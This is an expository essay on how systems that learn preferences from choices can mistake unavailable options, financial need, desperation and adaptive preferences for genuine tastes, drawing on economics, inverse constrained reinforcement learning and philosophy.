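With data on many people, an analyst can sometimes estimate which options were closed to them. In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, Agarwal and Somaini (2025) did this for kidney dialysis in California, where clinics with limited space turn some patients away and the data show only where each patient ended up. They estimate that a patient's first-choice clinic accepts them only 59.1 per cent of the time. An analyst who ignored the refusals would conclude that patients like the largest clinics best.

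Agarwal and Somaini used two outside sources of variation to separate what patients wanted from what they could get. Distance to a clinic affects how much a patient wants to go there, and they assume it doesn't affect whether the clinic has room. An unusually high caseload in the week a patient starts treatment affects whether the clinic has room but not how much the patient wants to go there. They prove that their general model needs both. Someone studying dangerous jobs would similarly need something like a hiring freeze unrelated to workers' preferences.

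Without such variation, analysts have to assume more or accept a range of answers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) shows that an analyst can learn something about preferences while knowing only the minimum number of options each person had. That may help with insurance customers, but for people in desperate circumstances the minimum could be one.

Machine learning has its own method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). The designer supplies the reward function, and the algorithm looks for restrictions that would explain the behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual loop:

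1. The algorithm works out the best behaviour with no restrictions, such as a straight path to a goal.
2. It compares this path with the demonstrations. If the demonstrators walked around some area, it marks the area as forbidden.
3. It works out the best behaviour that avoids the forbidden area.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until its own behaviour matches the demonstrations.

The worker signed up for the asbestos job, so an algorithm given that this job was worth 4 to him and the warehouse job 8 would infer that the warehouse job was closed to him. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) automates this kind of reasoning for robots. Its program searches near each demonstration for behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats any it finds as evidence of a restriction.

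These methods need a good deal of information beforehand. Zhang and colleagues explain that methods from control theory usually require the designer to know how actions change the world and what form the restriction takes. ICRL can work without this knowledge, but it often needs either trial and error or recordings of behaviour that may break the rules. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids both requirements by learning from the demonstrations how actions change the world, but its main version must still be given the reward function.

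Anyone trying to learn a person's values can't meet that requirement, because the reward function is what they are trying to learn. If the restrictions are unknown too, the data may not be enough to identify either. A man with d = 1 who had a safe job available accepts the dangerous one 73 per cent of the time, and a man with d = 6 who had no alternative accepts it 98 per cent of the time, so a single acceptance fits both cases well. Liu and colleagues report that infinitely many combinations of rewards and restrictions can explain the same demonstrations. Some researchers get a unique answer by assuming that rewards and restrictions are both simple weighted sums of chosen features. Others decide by hand which features belong to the task and treat the rest as restrictions. With either approach, researchers still need to find out whether the safe job was available.

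Even with a known reward function, an algorithm can confuse a restriction with a dislike. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short route earns 10 and a long one earns 9, but the demonstrator always takes the long one. Either the short route is closed to her, or she dislikes it enough to lower its value to her by, say, 2 points. Suppose the reward for the long route then drops to 7. She will keep taking it if the short route is closed, but if she merely dislikes the short route, she will switch to it, because 10 − 2 is more than 7. Similarly, a worker who was shut out of the warehouse will apply when it reopens, but one who hates warehouses may not.

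Data from several people in the same situation can help. Liu and colleagues describe a method that infers a shared restriction from the behaviour of people who want different things. If men with very different tastes all fail to take warehouse jobs, those jobs were probably closed to them. The method is deliberately pessimistic and treats anything outside the range of observed behaviour as forbidden, so it would also treat a job as unavailable if it didn't appeal to anyone in the sample.

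Confidence-aware versions let the designer choose how cautious to be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that takes a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and aims to return a restriction at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each course of action, it estimates a distribution over how likely the action is to be permissible, and uses a value near the bottom of that distribution. With few demonstrations, the distribution is wide, so the restriction is strict. If the restriction leaves too little reward, the designer knows to collect more. At 70 per cent confidence, the rate of violations fell below 30 per cent in four of five simulated robot tasks. Raising the confidence level reduced violations further, but also reduced reward.

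A stricter restriction leaves a smaller choice set, so this algorithm errs toward including too few options, the opposite of what Freedman and colleagues advise. That is the better error for attractive options in choices made under pressure. If a system is unsure whether a worker could have taken a warehouse job and assumes they couldn't, it won't mistake their acceptance of a dangerous job for indifference to danger. But the algorithm's guarantee assumes a known reward function and demonstrators who behave optimally, so it does not cover a frightened worker whose values are unknown.

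Many applications of ICRL are in driving and robotics, where most restrictions are safety rules that demonstrators accept and a robot should follow. But the closed warehouse is an obstacle the worker wants removed. A system that learned the closure as a rule might steer him away from warehouse jobs even after they became available.

### When an AI adviser misreads the menu

A system can also get the options wrong when it gives advice. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI agent that recommends one option from each menu a person might face, but may misread the menu. If the real menu is S, the agent recommends whichever option in its interpreted menu, I(S), ranks highest in its own preference order. I(S) can leave out real options or include ones the person doesn't have. Such an agent might tell the asbestos worker to hold out for the warehouse job.

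Kops and Tsakas first assume only monotonicity, which means that adding options to the real menu never removes any from the menu as the agent interprets it. An observer can then test whether the agent's recommendations fit some stable preference order, but often can't tell which one. Every recommendation might suit the person even though the agent's preferences differ from hers. That difference could show up later if the agent began to interpret menus differently.

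Double monotonicity, a stronger condition, requires one interpreted menu to contain another exactly when the first real menu contains the second. The agent can then misread menus only by swapping the labels on the options, and an observer can work out both the swaps and the preferences. The agent's advice is consistent but may still be useless. In one example with three options, the agent mistakes each option for another, and four of its seven recommendations are not on the real menu. Kops and Tsakas rule this out by adding idempotence, meaning that interpreting an already interpreted menu changes nothing. An agent that meets both conditions reads every menu correctly, and its recommendations satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference.

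An easy test follows from the model, though Kops and Tsakas do not report trying it on real AI systems. A developer can give the agent menus with a single option. If the menu contains only the asbestos job and the agent recommends the warehouse, the agent has misread the menu. Passing this test isn't enough, since an agent that always recommends an option on the menu may still be overlooking others. Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer who knows only that the recommendations are always on the menu can infer nothing about the agent's preferences.

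### Questions to ask and records to keep

A person may be wrong about which options he has. In *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked German employees how their pay would change if they had to move to their next-best employer, and compared the answers with what had happened to coworkers who left involuntarily. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10 per cent expected a change of only 1 per cent, and those in low-paying firms were too pessimistic about wages elsewhere. These were ordinary employees, and the asbestos worker may know even less. An analyst should infer his values from the options he believed he had. The real options matter for helping him, since he may only need to hear about a better job.

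Asking people which options they considered can also mislead. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) cautions that the alternatives people list probably indicate their preferences. A man who hates warehouse work may not mention a warehouse that was hiring. It is safer to ask separately what was available, what he knew about and what he tried, and to check the answers against vacancy records where possible.

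| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What would have happened if you had refused? | The consequence and how soon it would have come, including hunger, eviction, debt or a threat |
| What else was open to you that day? | Each option, with its pay, its risks and the dates when it was available |
| Did you know about it at the time? | The options the person believed they had, separately from the real ones |
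| Could you have taken it? | Obstacles such as travel costs, missing papers, childcare or a late first payday |
| Did you try for anything else? | Applications, requests for help and refusals |
| How did this offer reach you? | Who chose which options to show the person, and on what basis |
| How does the analyst know? | The source for each option and a probability that it was really available |

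How the offer arrived matters even when the list of options is complete. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food-delivery platform where half the users prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform adds an expensive second sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, and shows it to 90 per cent of the sushi lovers but only 10 per cent of the pizza lovers. Among users who see it, 90 per cent order from the first sushi restaurant, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. The new restaurant has no effect on anyone's choice, but the difference between the two groups makes it look as though seeing it makes people want sushi.

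Wang proves that perfectly rational people could produce any pattern of choices if the menus they see depend on their preferences. An employment agency that sends dangerous jobs mainly to people who have accepted them before could produce similarly misleading data. Wang proposes recording how often each menu appears as well as what people choose from it. In the restaurant example, these records show that between 45 and 50 per cent of people would order from the first sushi restaurant if everyone saw all three restaurants.

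## Correcting for urgent need

Suppose two women each sell a gold ring to the same dealer, and neither would have taken less than 200 for it. The first inherited her ring from her grandmother and is selling it because the power company will cut her off on Friday. The second got hers from an ex-husband and has savings. An analyst who lists each woman's options correctly would still be wrong to take 200 as the measure of how much she cared about her ring.

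### What a low asking price shows

Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, describe each trader with two numbers. One is the value of the good to her, v. The other is her marginal value of money, m, which is how much one more unit of money improves her life at her present level of resources. Selling at price p gains her m × p and costs her v, so she sells if p is at least v/m. Her reservation price, the lowest she will accept, is therefore

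r = v / m

If the grandmother's ring is worth 8 to its owner and each unit of money is worth 0.04 to her, her reservation price is 8/0.04 = 200. If the ex-husband's ring is worth 2 and money is worth 0.01 to its owner, hers is 2/0.01 = 200 as well. The first woman values her ring four times as much, but she also needs the money four times as much. (The price she actually gets depends on bargaining power too, so the analyst needs to know the lowest price she would have accepted.)

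In a 2018 version of the paper, Dworczak and colleagues give a simple example of how need lowers prices across a whole market. Sellers' values for an object are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and m measures their need for money, so the share who will sell at a low price p is m × p. At a price of 0.25, a quarter of them sell if m is 1, and half sell if m is 2. An observer who assumed that m was 1 in both markets would conclude that the second group valued the object half as much, when the groups differed only in their need for money.

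Need also affects who appears in the records. In a later 2018 version, Dworczak and colleagues point out that people who sell at a low price tend to value money highly, while people who buy tend to value it less. The poorest would-be buyers buy nothing. A dataset of completed trades will therefore contain many poor sellers and few poor buyers, and an analyst who treats it as a sample of everyone's tastes will misjudge both sides of the market.

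No amount of trading data fixes this, because v and m affect a trader's behaviour only through their ratio, r. Suppose an analyst knows how many people would sell at every price, and so knows how r is distributed. In the *Supplement to "Redistribution Through Markets"* (2021), Dworczak and colleagues show that she can still choose m to be any positive function of r, set v equal to r × m, and fit the behaviour perfectly. She could set m to 1 for everyone and attribute every difference in price to taste, or set m to 1/r, which makes v equal to 1 for everyone, and attribute every difference to need.

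A marginal value of money is also meaningful only in a comparison, either between the first woman and someone else or between her today and her in a month when the bills are paid. Doubling both v and m for her alone would not change any of her predicted choices.

### Assumptions that separate need from taste

To get v and m separately, the analyst has to assume something beyond the prices, such as that everyone values the good about equally. *What If Markets Maximized Both Efficiency and Fairness?* (Walsh, 2021) reports how Mohammad Akbarpour, one of the economists behind the model, decides when this is reasonable. If one person will pay $10 for a Taylor Swift ticket and another will pay $100, nobody can tell whether the second is richer or a bigger fan, because musical tastes vary so much. If two people have the same cancer and one can pay $10,000 for treatment while the other can pay $100,000,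 the first is probably poorer, since both presumably want to live.

People differ less in how much they want healthy lungs or cancer treatment than in how much they want concert tickets. So if the asbestos worker accepts very little extra pay for breathing dust, he is more likely to be short of money than unusually indifferent to lung disease. US regulators make a similar assumption when they value safety rules. Economists use wages to estimate how much extra pay workers demand for a small extra risk of death. If workers want $1,200 a year for a risk of 1 in 10,000, the implied value of preventing one death is $12 million. Agencies then apply one such figure to everybody, whatever their income, so a poor worker's life doesn't count for less because he would take the same risk for $300.

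The assumption of equal need is weaker than it looks, even for medicine. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues note in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) that demand for healthcare depends on both need and ability to pay. A poor person who spends little on it may be healthy, or may be very ill and spending all she can. Analysts who assumed equal need would badly misjudge the second case, so they should at least compare people with the same diagnosis.

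Another approach uses a second good. Suppose one man will work an extra hour at night for 10 and an hour in asbestos dust for 20. A second man wants 40 for the night hour and 60 for the dusty one. On the prices for dust alone, the second man seems to mind it three times as much. But within each man's pair of prices, m cancels out:

(v of dust / m) ÷ (v of night work / m) = v of dust / v of night work

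The first man minds an hour of dust as much as 2 hours of night work, and the second minds it as much as 1.5 hours. If both men dislike night work equally, then the first man minds the dust more, even though he asks for less money to work in it, and money is worth four times as much to him as to the second.

Each man's two prices can be soundly compared with each other as long as his circumstances were the same when he named them. Comparing one man with the other depends entirely on the assumption about night work, which no choice by either man could test. The first man would name the same two prices even if he hated night work, dust and poverty three times as intensely as the analyst supposed. A designer who needs only each person's own trade-offs can avoid the assumption by asking about swaps that don't involve money.

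### Weighting by income

When a system has to combine many people's choices, the usual correction is to multiply each person's money values by a weight based on income:

weight = (average income / own income)^e

The exponent e is the percentage by which the marginal value of money falls when income rises by 1 per cent. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra unit of money to them if e is 1, and divides it by about 2.6 if e is 1.4.

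Suppose two people bid for the same thing in a place where the average income is 40,000. One earns 10,000 and bids 100, and the other earns 100,000 and bids 1,000.

| e | Weighted bid of 100 at income 10,000 | Weighted bid of 1,000 at income 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 632 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 1.4 | 696 | 277 |

Without weighting, the richer bidder seems to want the thing ten times as much as the poorer one. At e = 1 they seem to want it equally, because the richer bidder bids ten times as much and is ten times as rich. At e = 1.4 the poorer bidder seems to want it two and a half times as much. The data are the same in every row, so the choice of e alone determines who seems to want it more.

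The figure of 1.4 comes from the US Office of Management and Budget, which allowed federal agencies to weight costs and benefits in this way, using median income instead of the average. According to Robinson, a researcher at Harvard, the office finalised the guidance in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. In Britain, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study for the Department for Transport, reviews a method for applying such weights to transport projects.

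Critics object that an analyst who picks e is presenting an ethical judgement as a measurement. A person's choices don't reveal the scale of her utility function, so they can't show that money matters more to her than to somebody else. The weights can also imply trade-offs that many people would reject. With median income at $75,000 and e at 1.4, a household earning $1 million gets a weight below 0.03, so taking a dollar from it would be worthwhile if a median household gained three cents. Hammitt (2026) concludes in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals* that every method of estimating how the marginal value of money varies between people needs strong assumptions, and that analysts will have to choose weights by judgement.

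Supporters of weighting reply that leaving the weights out is a judgement too. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that unweighted dollars are biased against people on low incomes, because the same improvement in someone's life corresponds to fewer dollars if they are poor. In the table, no weighting is the row where e is 0, and few people believe its assumption that a dollar matters as much to a millionaire as to a family facing eviction.

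The reply is a convincing argument against setting e to 0, but it doesn't show that 1.4 is better than 1. A designer should run the analysis with several values of e and report which conclusions change. Here, the poorer bidder comes out ahead for any e above 1.

Some of the dispute also disappears if the question is about one person. Suppose the system has to predict what the poorer bidder would offer if her income rose to 40,000. If the thing is worth as much to her as before, and her marginal value of money falls as the formula assumes, she would bid 400 at e = 1 and 696 at e = 1.4. The arithmetic is the same as in the table, but these are predictions about her behaviour, which the analyst could check by following people whose incomes change. Adding her bid to other people's involves a judgment about how much she matters compared with them, but predicting what she would choose if she were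 less desperate does not.

### Where income is a poor measure of need

Income weights are least reliable for the people under the most pressure. As income approaches zero, the weight grows without limit, so a few very poor people can dominate the total. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's report recommends admittedly arbitrary caps of 5 and 0.2, partly because researchers know little about the marginal value of money at very low and very high incomes. The upper cap reduces the poorer bidder's 696 to 500. In the United States, it applies to incomes below about $14,000, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for household size, so it will limit the weights of many people making pressured choices.

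The same report describes several ways ordinary income data distort the weights. Income before taxes and benefits makes poor households look poorer than they are. Household income does not account for how many people have to live on it. Analysts who know only an income band often use the weight at its midpoint, which is too low because the weight rises steeply towards the bottom of the band. For example, if people are spread evenly between 10,000 and 30,000, the overall average income is 40,000 and e is 1.4, the weight at the midpoint is 2.6, but the average weight is 3.1.

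Two people with the same income can also differ greatly in how much they need money. Doligalski and colleagues model this with a subsistence level, a minimum that people must spend on everything other than the good being studied. Suppose two people each have 10,000 and need 8,000 for food and rent. One of them also needs medicine that costs 3,000. She has to go without a third of it, so extra money is worth more to her than to the other. A formula based on income gives them the same weight. A better measure would start from what each person has left after unavoidable costs.

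### Gambling below a threshold

The income formula treats the marginal value of money as falling smoothly as people get richer, but it doesn't fall smoothly for someone who is about to lose her home. An extra 100 may be nearly worthless to her if she will still be evicted, and the next 100 may prevent the eviction. This can make her choices between risky and safe options look very strange.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether poverty makes people more or less cautious. Poor people may avoid risk because they can't absorb a loss, or take risks because they have little left to lose. Most studies in rich countries find that poorer people take fewer risks, but some of the poorest farmers in India were extremely willing to take them. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) try to reconcile these findings with a desperation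 threshold, the level of resources below which basic needs go unmet. The idea comes from research on foraging animals. A small bird in winter that has just enough energy to survive the night should avoid risky feeding spots, but a bird that will otherwise starve by morning should try one.

Their utility function is

U(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) + x/50, where the second term applies only if x is above 0

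Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and x is the person's resources, measured from the threshold. The first term is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat far below the threshold, rises steeply around it and then flattens again. The second term adds a slow, steady gain for people above the threshold. The curve bends upwards below the threshold, so a possible gain outweighs an equal possible loss, but it bends downwards just above the threshold, where the loss matters more.

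Suppose one unit of x stands for 100 euros, and a person can have either a 50 per cent chance of 800 euros or a smaller sum for certain. The certain sum that she would find exactly as good as the gamble depends on where she starts:

| Starting position | Certain sum as good as a 50% chance of €800 |
|---|---|
| €600 below the threshold | about €585 |
| €100 above the threshold | about €141 |
| €5,000 above the threshold | €400 |

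All three people have the same utility function, but because the gamble pays 400 on average, the person in the first row looks eager to gamble, the second very risk-averse, and the third risk-neutral.

### How a learner mistakes need for a love of risk

A woman who needs 600 to keep her home fits the first row. She prefers a 50 per cent chance of 800 to a certain 500, because only the gamble could save her home.

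Now suppose a learning system assumes that everyone's utility for winning an amount x is x^a. In this common model, a person with a above 1 likes risk and a person with a below 1 avoids it. The system reasons as follows:

1. She chose the gamble, so half of 800^a must exceed 500^a.
2. Dividing by 500^a gives 1.6^a > 2.
3. Taking logarithms gives a > ln 2 / ln 1.6, which is about 1.47.

The system records a lasting love of risk that she doesn't have. Because choices under this form of utility depend only on the ratio between the sums, the system will predict that she would prefer a 50 per cent chance of 80,000 to a certain 50,000. A financial adviser built on this estimate might put any savings she later had into something like a coin toss. If the system had observed her in a month when she was 100 above the threshold, she could have chosen a certain 200 over the original gamble, and the system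 would have inferred an a below 0.5.

Asking her again with both sums doubled would expose the mistake. She would then choose between a 50 per cent chance of 1,600 and a certain 1,000. A person whose a is above 1.47 would still gamble, but this woman would take the 1,000 and keep her home. More generally, a designer can calculate utility from what a person would have after the choice, including her existing assets and debts, instead of from the winnings alone. This requires asking what she needs the money for and when.

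The threshold can also explain behavior that an observer might attribute to bad character. In *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2023) simulated people who all had the same goals and could steal from one another. They set the penalties so that stealing lost money on average, but it was still generally the best choice for people below the threshold, because a small chance of getting back above it was worth more to them than the likely loss. A system that inferred values from these simulated thefts would wrongly conclude that the agents had a taste for stealing.

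### The evidence for a threshold

To test the model on real people, de Courson and colleagues surveyed 472 adults, 232 in France and 240 in Britain, once a month for a year from September 2022. On average, each person completed about ten of the twelve surveys. Each survey included seven hypothetical choices between a 50 per cent chance of 800 euros and a guaranteed sum, which rose in steps from 100 to 700 euros. The researchers measured risk-taking by the number of times a person chose the gamble.

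The researchers measured resources in two ways. The objective measure compared household income with the month's spending on housing, water, energy and local taxes. The subjective measure combined people's own estimates of their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.27).

The model predicts a V-shape, in which risk-taking declines as resources fall, then rises again among the very poorest. With subjective resources, a fit of two connected straight lines showed this pattern. Only 3.9 per cent of observations fell below the turning point, and the slope was 19 times steeper below it than above. But a smooth curve did not fit the same data significantly better than a straight line.

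The prediction failed for objective measures of resources. No curve fitted better than a straight line, with risk-taking falling as people got poorer. The two-line model did produce a V, but its turning point was at the extreme bottom of the data and the slope below it was not significantly different from zero.

A weaker prediction held up better. If some poor people are just above their threshold and others just below, their risk-taking should vary more than that of richer people, even if the researchers can't tell who is where. It did vary more, on both measures. Among people who said they were finding it very difficult to manage financially, the variance was 35 per cent higher than among everyone else. Extreme answers were also more common among the poorest:

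| Group of survey answers | Took no gambles | Took more than four gambles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.4% | 6% |
| Lowest 5% in objective resources | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Lowest 5% in subjective resources | 23.7% | 12% |

Anyone who took more than four gambles must have turned down at least one certain sum larger than the gamble's average payout. The rise in such answers was statistically significant only for subjective resources. The model also predicts that individual poor people will switch between caution and gambling from month to month. This switching appeared with objective resources but was not significant with subjective ones.

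de Courson and colleagues suggest that people may simply know their own position better than a formula does, since they can take account of savings and of costs they expect. They also acknowledge a less convenient explanation. Someone in a panic for other reasons might both report a high risk of destitution and be readier to gamble. The data show associations and can't settle whether poverty caused the behaviour. Other evidence does suggest that short-term changes in resources matter. A study of older Americans found that those who relied most on social security were willing to take more risks shortly before their payments arrived.

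The evidence is too weak to justify programming a particular threshold into a system, but it is a good reason not to apply the same risk correction to all poor people. Most of the poorest respondents were not gamblers, and a system that assumed desperation made everyone reckless would be wrong about more of them than a system that assumed desperation made everyone cautious.

### Whether scarcity impairs judgement

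So far we have assumed that the poor person chooses well in a bad situation. Scarcity might also make people choose badly, by taking up attention they would otherwise give to the decision. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) tested the reasoning and attention of Indian sugarcane farmers before the harvest, when money was short, and again afterwards. The farmers did worse before the harvest.

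Later work has been less consistent. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The two groups did about equally well on cognitive tests and made decisions of similar quality. People still waiting for their pay were more eager to have money immediately but no more impatient about when to do a tedious task, so they may just have needed the cash. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 experiments on the psychological effects of scarcity, with results that ranged from clear successes to clear failures. Many of those experiments used reminders of scarcity instead of actual poverty, so the payday study is closer to the choices at issue here. However, a harvest may change a family's finances much more than a payday does.

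de Courson and colleagues looked for confusion in their own survey. They counted an answer as inconsistent if someone refused a gamble that was better than another one they accepted. About 6.5 per cent of answers were inconsistent, and people with fewer resources gave them no more often than others. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on what anyone values. But it comes from a short, hypothetical task that people did at home, and someone deciding in an hour whether to sign a contract may make more mistakes.

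### A noise parameter that varies with circumstances

A designer who believes that scarcity impairs judgement could lower β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann choice model, for people under pressure. The difficulty is that β is easily confused with the marginal value of money. With noise included, the probability that someone sells at price p is

P(sell) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m × p − v)))

β multiplies both m and v. If the analyst assumes that both ring owners have a β of 1, she can now tell them apart by making them a range of offers. At 250, the first woman sells with a probability of 88 per cent and the second with a probability of 62 per cent, because the extra 50 matters more to the first. But if the second woman has a β of 4, her probability is also 88 per cent, and the two match at every other price as well. One woman needs money badly, and the other just makes fewer mistakes.

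Assuming the same β for everyone is another way to separate need from taste, but it fails if scarcity makes people's choices noisier. Suppose a poor seller's m is four times the average and her β is half the average. A system that assumes her β is average will estimate her m at only twice the average, and so will correct for half of her need.

Guessing too high a β is usually worse than guessing too low. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues show why in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person always picks the best option, her true values are among the best-fitting explanations of her choices whatever β the system assumes. If she makes a mistake, the probability that the system gives to her true values falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if two options differ by 2 under her true values, the chance that she picks the worse one is 27 per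 cent if β is 0.5, 12 per cent if it is 1, and only 0.25 per cent if it is 3. If she does pick the worse one, a system that assumes a β of 3 will favour some other set of values under which her choice was sensible.

Setting β very low for everyone in poverty means the system learns little from their choices. If β is a quarter as large, the system needs four times as many choices to shift its beliefs by the same amount. Poor people often leave fewer records to begin with, so the system would rely mostly on its starting assumptions about them.

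Measuring β is better than guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues give people calibration tasks in which the researchers specify the goal, so any departure from the best answer is an error. In simulations, they fitted β to five responses for each of four known goals. The fitted value improved the inference even when the simulated person's errors were systematic, such as giving too little weight to the future. A designer studying people under financial pressure could give the same people such tasks in the week before payday and the week after, and let β vary only if the error rates differ.

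The designer should also include need in the values before adjusting the noise. If the system counted only winnings, the woman's gamble to save her home would look irrational, and lowering β would treat it as a mistake. The system would then predict that she would choose the certain 500 next time, when she would in fact gamble again.

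## Judging preferences that have adapted to deprivation

Imagine that the asbestos worker has a month's rent in the bank and knows the warehouse is hiring at the same wage. He takes the asbestos job anyway and says he wouldn't want any other. His town had never offered men any other work before, and over the years he had stopped wanting any.

Correcting for limited options and financial need makes no difference, because he could have taken the safer job and was not short of money. A system that learned his preference accurately might still be wrong to treat it as a guide to what is good for him.

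Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, distinguishes adaptive preferences from trade-offs. His example is a gay man from a religious community that abhors his sexuality. If the man would rather have a relationship with a woman and stay in the community than have one with a man and lose his place there, he is making a trade-off and may still prefer men. His preference is adaptive only if he has come to prefer a relationship with a woman whether or not he would keep his place in the community. Someone who knew only that he had married a woman couldn't tell which was true.

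### Sour grapes and character planning

The term comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983. Elster starts from La Fontaine's fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. For a utilitarian who judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing when he is denied the grapes. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his tastes can hardly justify denying them to him.

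Elster thought the problem was that the fox's preference changed unconsciously. If the fox had admitted that he couldn't reach the grapes and deliberately cultivated a taste for sweeter, lower-hanging fruit, he would have known why he wanted it. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate change character planning.

Few people know where their tastes came from, so unconscious formation alone can't make a preference suspect. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, prefers a narrower test from the philosopher Ben Colburn, under which a preference is suspect if it couldn't survive the person learning what caused it. Suppose a woman gave up her dream of becoming a scientist. If she learns that she did so because she had more talent for her present work, she can accept that as a good reason. If she learns that a sexist teacher subtly undermined her, she can't accept his view that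 women aren't cut out for science as her reason, because she doesn't believe it. She must then find another reason for her preference or give it up.

An observer can apply Colburn's test by telling the person what explains her preference and seeing whether she keeps it. But the test doesn't detect the most thorough adaptation, because a woman who has come to agree with the teacher will hear the explanation and say that he was right.

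### Sen and Nussbaum on satisfaction

Amartya Sen's examples of adaptation include a hopeless beggar, a dominated housewife and a hardened unemployed person, who take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering to survive. Many such people know they are suffering and consciously try not to dwell on it, so, as Begon points out, they are not obviously fooling themselves.

Sen used cases of people adapting to deprivation to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. Suppose a housewife whose husband controls her money and movements rates her life at 8 out of 10, and a lawyer who has just missed a promotion rates his at 5. A government that helped the least satisfied people first would help the lawyer before the housewife, and she would wait longer the more she had adapted to her situation.

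Martha Nussbaum concludes that policy needs a standard from outside people's preferences. She proposes a list of central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be, such as having bodily integrity and good health. She considers a preference unreliable if it formed under restricted options and is for something people ought not to prefer. She acknowledges that the list includes many things that women in the past did not want for themselves and that some women today do not pursue.

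An analyst with a list can identify the housewife's situation as bad without asking how she feels about it, but must also overrule anyone who sincerely disagrees with the list. Because health is on the list, the asbestos worker's preference looks suspect whatever reasons he gives.

### Khader's account

Serene Khader, who writes mainly about women in poor countries, also judges adaptive preferences by how well people's lives go, but she sets more conditions before doubting a preference. On her definition, which Begon quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is incompatible with the person's basic well-being, was formed under unjust conditions, and is of a sort that would disappear if the person had better conditions or information. An oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango doesn't count because it does her no harm, and neither does a rich climber's preference for dangerous mountains,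 because deprivation didn't cause it.

Khader rejects definitions of adaptive preferences based on a lack of autonomy. In *Adaptive preferences*, she argues that they encourage outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives and imply, without good evidence, that deprived people reflect less than others do. According to a review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she sees the oppressed as agents making reasonable choices within narrow limits. A person may accept some of the ideas that justify her oppression and question others. She may be mistaken about facts rather than values, or she may be giving up one part of her well-being to protect another.

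She assumes that people generally want to flourish. The asbestos worker would therefore probably want safer work if he had lived with real alternatives, but this is a prediction that he could prove wrong.

### Begon's alternative

Begon thinks the search for a single definition is a mistake, because a preference can be a reliable guide for one purpose and a poor one for another. She separates two kinds of unreliability:

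- A well-being adaptive preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests. It fails Colburn's test.
- A justice adaptive preference is a poor guide to what the person is owed. It may be entirely rational.

If a disabled student doesn't apply to university because the universities near her treat disabled people badly, her choice is sensible, and anyone advising her should take it seriously. But a government can't cite her choice as proof that disabled people don't value education, or that she gave up university voluntarily. Conversely, a deaf man may have lost interest in music for reasons he would reject if he knew them. If he has other ways to enjoy art, Begon sees no injustice for the state to correct.

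This distinction is useful to designers because different systems can use the same record of choices. A system that suggests jobs to the asbestos worker this week has good reason to take his liking for the work into account. But a system used to advise a ministry on which training courses the town needs shouldn't treat that liking as evidence that nobody there wants training.

### Defences of adaptation

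Much adaptation is harmless or even beneficial. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A case from the philosopher David Enoch, which Pettigrew borrows, supports Bruckner's view. A teenager wants above all to be a great composer, then learns that she lacks the talent but could be a very good philosopher, and she comes to prefer philosophy. It would be strange to tell her that she really prefers music, or to advise her to spend her life on something she does badly.

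Adaptation can also protect people. The economist von Weizsäcker notes that people with adaptive preferences are harder to exploit than people with the opposite kind. Someone who always wanted whatever she didn't have would pay to swap a red coat for a blue one, then pay again to swap it back. In *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?*, he extends the standard economic model to include a tendency to value the status quo more highly, and shows that steps which people regard as improvements never lead them back to where they started. Economists can therefore still do welfare analysis when preferences adapt. But the result doesn't help the asbestos worker much, because a person who values what he has may see no improvement worth making.

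Elizabeth Barnes's objection concerns whose preferences get labelled adaptive. Disabled people report welfare no lower than other people's, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this hard to believe and can explain it away as adaptation. Barnes warns, in a passage that Begon quotes, that a misapplied theory of adaptive preferences can "entrench pre-existing biases". A system that discounted every wheelchair user's report of contentment would be discarding evidence from the people who know most about using a wheelchair, because it conflicted with the assumptions of less informed people.

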